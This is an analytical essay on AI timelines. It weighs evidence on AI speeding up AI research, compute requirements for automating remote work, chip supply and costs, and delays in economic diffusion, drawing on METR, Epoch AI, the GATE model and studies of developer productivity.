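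The public figure rests on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from October 2025 the score grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

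METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that many of the measured tasks have clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Still, several well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

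Cotra estimated how much AI would have to help researchers for growth in model capability to double. Capability depends on software and training compute, whose growth rates add. If hardware growth did not change, software progress would have to be three times as fast if software had supplied half of past growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it had supplied two thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3. She then assumed a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, in which labour must rise by the square of the desired speedup, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, she thought the current figure might be about 10, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

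Her assumption of an elasticity of 1 rules out a ceiling. An elasticity of 0.8, again with equal weights, would require 5 to 14 times the labour for the same speedup, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and the staff's figure fits that just as well. At 0.5, even unlimited labour would only just reach the bottom of Cotra's range. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, METR's finding is strong evidence against a tight bottleneck but almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling at 16 times today's pace.

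Davidson reaches a similar judgement by splitting the loop into links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The METR figures convinced him that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, since two years of progress had added a surprising amount of labour. He raised his estimate of the second link only slightly. The finding counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster, but not against the view he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. He thinks the loop could still go either way.

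He also observes that doubters have to explain the faster progress. If AI did not supply much labour, then either research became more productive for other reasons or inputs such as staff or experimental compute grew faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experimental compute did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held at its usual level, progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times the labour. If experimental compute rises in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

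This is partly an inference from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders cannot confirm it because of the redactions. OpenAI's data have a similar problem. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, and researchers who used coding agents more ran more experiments, but eWeek notes that available compute had also grown substantially. Tadepalli's argument bears on the software-only singularity. If AI speeds up research only when companies also supply more chips for experiments, the acceleration at Anthropic is an early case of the wider loop that Erdil accepts, in which compute has to grow along with research effort.

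### How much AI helps individual researchers

Other studies use evidence besides a company's benchmark scores to test whether better models lead to more research labour. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so output did not rise eightfold. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled how much a researcher could do. Some of his colleagues disagree, and much of the result depends on the assumption about quality, which is uncertain because AI can easily write long code.

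METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey or a count of lines of code, though the study is a pilot with a single task. It also measures how much one step in model quality adds, rather than how much AI helps in total, because both groups used AI. The task suits AI well because it is quick to check whether a program runs faster.

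It has become hard to compare programmers' work with and without AI. METR's earlier trials randomly decided whether programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down, while newer data pointed to a speedup. But METR (2026) found that by then developers avoided submitting tasks they would hate to do by hand. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the measured speedup was likely too low. The results changed direction within about a year, so early trials are a poor basis for predicting that AI will not help researchers.

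### Discoveries that need scale

Erdil's remaining objection is to how the model treats *A*. It assumes that better software makes all chips more productive, whatever the size of the AI system. Erdil, who has worked on several attempts to measure software progress, thinks this is often wrong. He thinks most important innovations take a lot of compute to discover and work only in large systems. If so, a developer that stopped increasing its training compute would miss the gains that appear only at the next size up. Past rates of software progress would also overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because they come from years when training runs were growing quickly.

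New information from Anthropic weakens this objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic also reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. If so, better methods have brought large gains without the enormous training runs that outsiders had assumed.

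The same article calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the argument about experiments. Kaplan's account also implies that AI needed to give Anthropic's researchers less help. If software had supplied 90% of past growth in capability, software progress would have to be only about 2.1 times as fast to double total growth. By Cotra's method, that takes about 4.5 times the labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, which is near the bottom of her range.

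Davidson sees no obvious bottlenecks at Anthropic, which he takes as slight evidence that progress doesn't depend strongly on scale. He still thinks progress might be much slower if training runs stopped growing. No leading developer has stopped scaling up its training runs, so nobody has yet observed AI-assisted research with a fixed stock of chips.

Data could also run short, because Erdil's definition holds real-world data fixed as well as chips. In the November discussion that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo replied that current systems' need for so much data is a research problem that would "melt away" once automated research sped up. He expects AI to learn quickly from all kinds of experience after that. This answers Erdil only if automated researchers can find more data-efficient methods with the chips and data they already have, which is in dispute.

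## How much computing power full automation would need

Erdil's third argument for long timelines is that even if AI could do every remote job, the world might not have enough chips for it to do them all. Based on Moravec's paradox, he expects AI to become slower and more expensive as it takes on work that comes naturally to people.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* includes a 1988 remark by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He thought this was because natural selection has had far longer to improve seeing and moving.

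Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age explains the pattern only if being better at the skill also helped an animal survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Computers exchange information much faster than people do, even though animals have communicated for a very long time, because communicating well brings little advantage while the rest of the species does it badly. Abstract reasoning is too recent for selection to have refined it much.

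Erdil also uses the paradox to predict which jobs AI will take over first. People differ little in skills that evolution has perfected, so those skills feel easy, while the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. A large gap between average and top performers with the same training therefore suggests that AI will learn the task early. In December 2024 he expected early automation of software engineering, abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, writing and composing, and much of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics to be automated last.

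The predictions about code and mathematics have held up well. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. AI has done less well at management. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a San Francisco shop whose AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning. Erdil had warned that a shortage of training data would be especially severe in management. Wiblin does not mention evolution and explains the whole pattern by how easily software can check a model's answers during training.

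Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that brains do efficiently. Because AI also needs more examples than a person to learn something, he concludes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now.

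The second reason is weaker than the first. A model that needs more examples to learn a skill does not necessarily need more computing power to use it. Translation models learn from far more text than anyone could read, yet they translate 1,000 times faster than people. The three speed comparisons also involve technologies of different ages. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, so the figure for arithmetic reflects about seventy years of hardware improvements, while Deep Research was new when Erdil wrote.

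Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox altogether. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he thinks it reflects the values of AI technologists more than any fact about which tasks are hard. Erdil's cost forecast could still hold if Narayanan is right, since it requires only that the speed advantage on newly automated tasks shrinks. But three hand-picked examples are weak evidence for that trend.

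### From brains to chips

A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. If one firing does about as much as one multiply-and-add step in an artificial neural network, the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. Erdil uses 10^15, which is also about the speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for AI computing. For all of humanity, that gives

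8 × 10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s

Erdil put all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That equals the brains of 4 million people, so the stock would have to grow 2,000-fold to match everyone. He then estimated what the world could afford in 20 years. If chips keep improving at their usual rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations, and spending of $10 trillion a year would support

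3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × $10^13 a year ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds a year ≈ 10^26 FLOP/s

This is about twelve times the total computing power of human brains. Erdil considered it a good default for the point at which AI work would become more important to the economy than human work.

Going from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 in 20 years takes average growth of only 66% a year, and the stock of chips has been growing much faster. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By Epoch AI's count, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Starting from Erdil's figure for the end of 2024, these rates give the following dates:

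| Growth of the stock per year | Matches all human brains | Reaches 10^26 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66-fold (implied by Erdil's 20 years) | end of 2039 | end of 2044 |
| 2.5-fold | spring 2033 (8 years) | early 2036 (11 years) |
| 3.3-fold | spring 2031 (6 years) | mid-2033 (8 years) |

The middle row assumes that the installed stock of chips grows as fast as sales. The stock is all past sales minus worn-out chips, so the two rates would be equal after a long period of steady growth. But sales grew even faster in 2023, about sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate, so older chips are a small part of the stock, and the stock grows slightly faster than sales. In 2025 the stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch.

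The table also assumes that someone pays for this computing power. Wiblin says that the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. If that continues, spending must rise by 75% a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from the $100 billion that customers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024, annual spending would reach about $10 trillion in 2033 and nearly $50 trillion in 2036, around two fifths of today's world output. The 2033 date requires the spending that Erdil called enormous, twelve years earlier than he assumed, and the 2036 date probably requires AI to have already enlarged the economy.

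### Which brains AI has to match

The hundredfold range in estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the date for matching all human brains by only about five years. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, so the date would be late 2030 if a brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and late 2035 if it runs at 10^16.

The choice of whom to count matters more. Erdil argues that AI needs as much computing power as the people who now do remote work, but his calculation counts everyone alive, including children, farmers and people who are asleep. If a billion people worldwide did remote work for 40 of the week's 168 hours, their brains would devote an average of about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s to it. If the combined computing power of chips grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2024, it would match that in mid-2029, nearly four years before it matched all of humanity.

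Epoch has since estimated the number of AI workers directly instead of inferring it from comparisons with the brain. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how many chips could be made from 2025 to 2027. It multiplies this by the number of agents each chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. These chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models. Because the agents never stop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

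These figures support Erdil's guess about present systems. If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, by his measure it would equal 60 to 140 million brains at the end of 2027, close to the number of top-tier agents that Li and Bye expect. A leading AI agent therefore seems to use about as much computing as a brain. The cheaper model uses perhaps a tenth of that or less, so the computing needed for a given level of skill could fall quickly.

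The same comparison weakens the case that the supply of chips will determine when automation happens. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. During working hours, those workers' brains do as much computing as about 24 million H100s running nonstop. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch released *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and at recent growth rates it would pass 24 million within a year. Many of those chips train models or do other work, but the world is at least close to having enough hardware to replace American knowledge workers, and AI still cannot do so.

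Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, lists four things that together should be enough to match a brain at any cognitive task: 10^15 FLOP/s to run the system, 10^24 operations to train it (a brain's activity over its first 30 years), as much data as a person takes in, and a good enough learning algorithm. He thought AI developers already had the first three for most tasks but still lacked the algorithm.

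To estimate when they might find the fourth, he treated evolution as a search that used at most 10^45 operations. Humanity had so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 on its own search, and he expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, that growth gives a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of reaching it. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, but said the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing to train and run the system. He expects them to do this for the first human-level systems, which is another reason he thinks those systems will need more computing than brains.

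### Faster and smarter workers

Some readers of the April 2025 essay objected that the calculation leaves out AI that is much faster or smarter than any person. Developers can already run a model more than ten times faster for customers who pay extra. If speed or exceptional talent is very valuable in some field, companies will use their scarce chips there first, long before they have enough to replace every office worker. Running the equivalent of 10,000 researchers at 50 times human speed would take 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s at Erdil's figure for the human brain, an eighth of the stock of Nvidia computing power at the end of 2024.

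Erdil concedes that a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, and that it can copy the most productive workers instead of average ones. He expects both advantages to make AI more productive than people for the same amount of computing in the long run, perhaps after AI has automated most of the economy. But he doesn't expect the first systems that can do all remote work to be much faster or more efficient than people.

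The two sides are partly predicting the dates of different events. A shortage of chips could delay the replacement of all remote workers without delaying a large speedup in a few fields. Whether such a speedup in AI research would then bring full automation sooner depends on how much additional thinking can achieve without more chips for experiments.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil cited the AI industry's revenue as evidence that AI had not yet put its advantages to use. In early 2025 the industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year from a few million H100-equivalents, or about $10,000 per chip. This is close to world output per person, so by this measure a chip was about as productive as a typical person. Revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved dramatically, and Erdil thought it might fall by 2030.

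Flat revenue per chip is weak evidence about productivity, because competition holds prices down and customers may get far more value from a chip than they pay for it. But if the usefulness of chips grew faster than their supply, the price of using one should rise.

Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the rental price of an H100, a chip designed in 2022, had risen 50% since December and was slightly higher than two years before. The price of a chip that old should have been falling, since better chips had arrived and the world's total computing power was tripling every year. Wiblin thinks it rose probably because the usefulness of AI models grew even faster than computing power. Supply cannot catch up quickly because the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

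Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. Its gross margin on running models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so each dollar it spent on running them brought in about $3.30, up from $1.60. Analysts disagree about which costs to include in this calculation, but revenue from the chips that serve Anthropic's customers has clearly risen.

Average revenue per chip worldwide has changed less. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Spread over the 15 million chips in Epoch's count, that would be about $13,000 per chip. If the number of chips has since grown another 2.6-fold, the latest yearly rate, the average would be about $5,000. This average leaves out other developers' revenue and includes many chips the two companies don't use, so it understates what their own chips earn. Erdil was probably right that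 the average would not rise much in the near term, but rents and margins rose well before AI had automated most of the economy, the point at which he expected a dramatic change.

### What AI work costs

Agents write much longer chains of reasoning than older models did, sometimes thousands of times longer, and every word takes computing power. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that AI was on course to cost more than the people it replaced. He changed his mind after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed the tasks behind METR's time horizons and found that, as the tasks AI completed successfully got longer, its cost stayed at about 3% of the cost of paying a person. The chains of reasoning had grown mainly because the tasks had become longer, and longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

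This counts against Erdil's forecast that AI's cost advantage will shrink as it takes on harder work. However, it is one analysis of one set of tasks, mostly involving software, where his own evolutionary argument predicts that AI will do well. The cost showed no upward trend even when Redwood counted failed attempts, but the data cannot show what it would cost to succeed at tasks that AI cannot yet do, which may be more expensive.

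AI that costs 3% as much as a human worker could also use as much computing as a brain. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Three per cent of the engineer's pay is $3, enough to rent the H100 for an hour and a half, and the chip is about as fast as Erdil's estimate of a brain. The AI costs so little in this example because chips are cheap compared with skilled people. If companies wanted to replace a billion workers before enough chips existed, they would bid up the rent, and the 3% would rise with it.

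Wiblin points out that a company could currently let AI think about 30 times as long about an important problem and still pay no more than it would pay a person. He expects this to give only a single jump in performance, often a modest one, because both people and AI get diminishing returns from thinking longer about the same question.

Erdil's prediction about long and complicated tasks has better support from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The paper estimates how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Nvidia's newest chips could produce if all of them ran one large open model. If each request contains 8,000 tokens to read, the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second. If each contains 128,000, which is more typical of a long session with a coding agent, they could produce 500 million, a fortyfold drop.

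The cause is partly memory. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and the stored data on everything earlier in the session, and moving all this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil counts FLOP/s, which leaves out part of what limits an agent and part of what makes new chips better. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both rates lasted, capacity to run agents would close a 2,000-fold gap in five years, while raw computing power would take eight. Epoch, however, expects the growth in capacity to slow.

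In May 2026 Epoch estimated that demand for computing power was growing roughly tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, but warned that its measures of demand were poor. It expected the largest models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. Those users would not necessarily get worse AI, because smaller models soon match what earlier, larger ones could do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A chip shortage is therefore most likely to delay the first systems able to do a job, which will probably be large and expensive to run. It will probably matter much less a year or two later.

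## Diffusion: from capable AI to a changed economy

Even if AI could do every remote job and there were enough chips to run it, the economy might take years to change. This wait is usually called diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to wide productive use. The term covers three delays with different causes, and different people emphasize each one.

One delay is adoption, because firms have to trust a new tool, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely mainly on this delay. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes their evidence that safety-critical uses of AI lag decades behind research. Organisations in safety-critical fields still prefer simple models because nobody can easily check in advance how a complicated one will behave. Epic's tool for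 predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts.

Missing inputs also cause delay. Even a firm eager to use AI gains little if it lacks the chips, data, machines or robots the AI needs to be productive. Erdil and other economics-minded forecasters who have worked at Epoch give this delay the most weight.

The last delay is physical work that takes time no matter how clever the planner is, such as growing cells or building a factory. Quinn (2026) points out in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that an AI agent can compile a program and read the error messages within milliseconds, but waits far longer if it asks a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory. Denain and Ho (2026) complain in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that hardly anyone has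 worked out how long such steps would take for particular technologies.

Better AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. AI that is easier to work with speeds up adoption but doesn't fix a shortage of robots. More investment can supply robots, but cells still take the same time to grow.

### Ordinary work before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict that AI will add more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than through scientific discovery. They expect this to hold even after AI surpasses people at every task. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, often say that scientific discovery will matter most.

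They begin with the sources of past growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research perhaps as much again, so formal research explains only about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from giving workers more capital. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. They estimate that 10% more labour of all kinds would raise US output by about 6%, around five times the effect of 10% more research.

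Erdil and Barnett also think research is hard to automate. Of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The rest involve work such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to replace a large share of ordinary workers before it automates research.

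AI research might be an exception if a software-only singularity is possible. Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of chips for experiments to stop one. To judge how soon, they use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is about 0.7. At that value, they estimate, the singularity would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

They conclude that the public will see several disruptive waves of job losses before AI greatly speeds up growth or science. Erdil relies on the same sequence in his case for long timelines, and applies it to algorithmic progress as well as growth.

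The growth figures don't fully support this order of events. According to Erdil and Barnett, the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If research labour has a fifth of the effect of general labour at a twentieth of the cost, an extra dollar spent on it adds about four times as much to output, although part of that effect comes from laboratory equipment. They answer that most of the benefit goes to other firms, so companies have little reason to pay for research. That is a good answer for most industries, but an AI company can use its own discoveries in its next model.

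Events in 2026 also went against the predicted order for AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI was speeding up AI development well before it had replaced a large share of ordinary workers. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects automated AI research to produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

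But AI research is unusual because people can do nearly all of it on computers. Its acceleration is weak evidence that medicine or materials science will speed up too, since the physical tasks Erdil and Barnett list are a more serious obstacle in those fields. Their claim about economic growth has therefore held up better than their claim about algorithms.

### GATE: a model of the automation loop

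Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model, released that March, of how AI could automate the economy. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Erdil started the project and built an early prototype.

The model begins with investment in computing. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes a price of about $30,000 for an H100 chip, which gives roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar. Hardware research raises the number of operations per dollar, *H*, and software research raises the useful work done by each operation, *S*. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(*H*·*S*). Hardware improvements apply only to new chips, but software improvements also apply to those already installed. In the model, chips also cost more when the world tries to buy them very quickly.

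Next, the model divides effective compute between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do them. Extra running time can partly make up for less training:

effective training = actual training × (running-time multiplier)^(1/m)

With *m* = 2, an AI that uses 100 times as much compute while working can do tasks that would otherwise need ten times as much training.

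Digital workers then join people, capital and fixed resources such as land in producing output. Progress on some tasks is worth less if others fall behind, a problem that economists call a Baumol effect. GATE controls its strength with a parameter ρ, which is −0.65 by default. In the standard formula for this kind of model, effective labour is

L = (average of l^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where *l* is the labour that goes into a task. The table shows how far *L* could rise above its starting level if AI supplied unlimited labour for some share of equally important tasks.

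| Share of tasks automated | Displaced people move to other tasks | Displaced people stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Tasks not yet automated limit output at every stage, but that limit can be well above today's output long before full automation. If the limit rose 2.5-fold over five years, it would grow about 20% a year, though output would grow that fast only if capital kept up.

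Finally, part of the new output pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital, and the loop repeats. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's present and future consumption.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. This fits Erdil's view that automation comes before rapid growth, but suggests that automating less than half of the economy's tasks might be enough.

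With its default settings, the GATE model gives economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho reject as far too aggressive. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, because global wages total about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually capture much of that. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and displaced workers can't change tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

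None of these brakes covers most of what people mean by diffusion. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, so automating a plumber's work requires no robot. It leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI, shortages of data, and laws that might reserve work for human lawyers or judges. It also leaves out progress in technologies unrelated to AI and the possibility of a software-only singularity, and these two omissions make its growth too slow. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions and not as its own forecasts. GATE gives good reason to doubt that a few hard tasks would hold growth near its present rate, but its estimates of when fast growth would begin are unreliable.

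### "AI as normal technology"

Williams groups Narayanan with Erdil and his former Epoch colleague Tamay Besiroglu as "responsible sceptics", who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. They expect very different outcomes in the long run.

Narayanan's (2026) keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. He expects AI to greatly amplify what people can do and advises them to build skills that complement it. By contrast, in the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its two authors wrote that AI would eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain.

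The economists' case for explosive growth depends on this difference, because it requires AI that can replace workers. If AI only makes a fixed number of people more productive, labour stays scarce and the feedback loop is much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept rapid progress in AI without expecting 30% growth at any date, while Erdil expects such growth and disputes only how soon it will come.

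They also treat the possibility of runaway AI progress differently. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a large exception, because recursive self-improvement is what people with short timelines predict. The slow adoption of earlier technologies is weak evidence about whether it will happen, but better evidence for his claim about jobs, which could be right even if AI research accelerates sharply.

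### More code, fewer finished products

Software development is a good place to look for adoption delays, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active a year earlier. The table gives the increase about five to seven months after adoption.

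| Output | Tools that autocomplete code | Agents that work alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases of software | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents brings the total increase in commits to about 180%, while releases rise by only 30%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because autonomous agents can't release software and the release figure excludes them. Without those agents, commits still rise by about 140%.

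Demirer and colleagues think people at the later stages hold the gains back. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If *g* is the gain at one stage, their two fitted values imply that the gain at the next is

(0.75·g^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Applying this five times, starting from an unlimited supply of code, gives only about 9% more releases. The calculation describes tools that help only with writing code, and Demirer and colleagues call the fit suggestive. Agents exceed this limit, probably because they also take over some of the later work.

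Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise either, even though the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, where much of the value could be. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer blames workflows designed before AI and recommends smaller teams, with more people working on the final stages.

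In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, and the company approached its target in the tenth month. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the extra pull requests were larger than before.

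The company had to change how it checked code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Gains were large in newer code and barely noticeable in the company's oldest projects.

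Ten months is short compared with the decades electricity took to change factories, but the conditions were unusually good because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on its use. It also measured success by the number of pull requests, which it had told engineers to increase, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean higher sales or profits.

The two studies also explain the growing gains differently. He et al. link them to each developer's accumulated use, while Demirer et al. think better models were the main cause, because the effect of Claude Code jumped when a new model arrived. If developers need months of practice, adoption will remain slow even when models improve quickly. If better models are the main cause, each release could bring gains almost at once. He et al. couldn't separate the effects of successive models, so their data are consistent with both explanations.

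### AI that replaces the employee

People with shorter timelines can reply that the tools in these studies speed up part of a job and leave people to do the rest. An AI that could replace a remote employee could use the same software, read the same messages and take instructions from the same manager, so the firm would need little reorganisation. The firm could also add AI reviewers as easily as AI programmers.

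The reply is strong for work that happens entirely on computers. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity describes how AI output combines with human effort, so it wouldn't apply to a project with no human stages. New firms could also start with AI workers and avoid old systems. The weak gains in the oldest code at the company He and colleagues studied suggest avoiding such systems would be an advantage.

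People would still need time to trust AI. A hospital that had used Epic's sepsis tool might want a long trial before letting AI make decisions about patients, and some laws would still require a human signature. The reply also assumes an AI that can do a whole job as well as an employee, including the parts nobody writes down. If it is right, adoption would be faster once such an AI exists, but that is no reason to expect one soon.

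### Building what is missing

AI office workers could help to build robots and factories, though this would take time. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and makes them more productive at physical jobs. AI-directed robots then replace people in fully autonomous factories. Forethought expects this process to start after AI software has begun to improve rapidly, and to move more slowly than the software at first. Later, it would supply more energy and chips for AI.

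The first stage could begin without any robots, which weakens the argument that AI must wait for equipment, but the second needs many. Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, point out that developers can copy software almost instantly, while manufacturers must build every robot from parts. Building enough robots would therefore take time even if they learned to do most manual work overnight.

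Robots can also run some experiments themselves. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes Nvidia's ENPIRE, software that puts physical robots through the same kind of autonomous trial and error that AI agents use with code. Clark calls this self-improvement loop crude. The loop removes the wait for a person to set up the next test, but each test still takes as long as the robot's movements.

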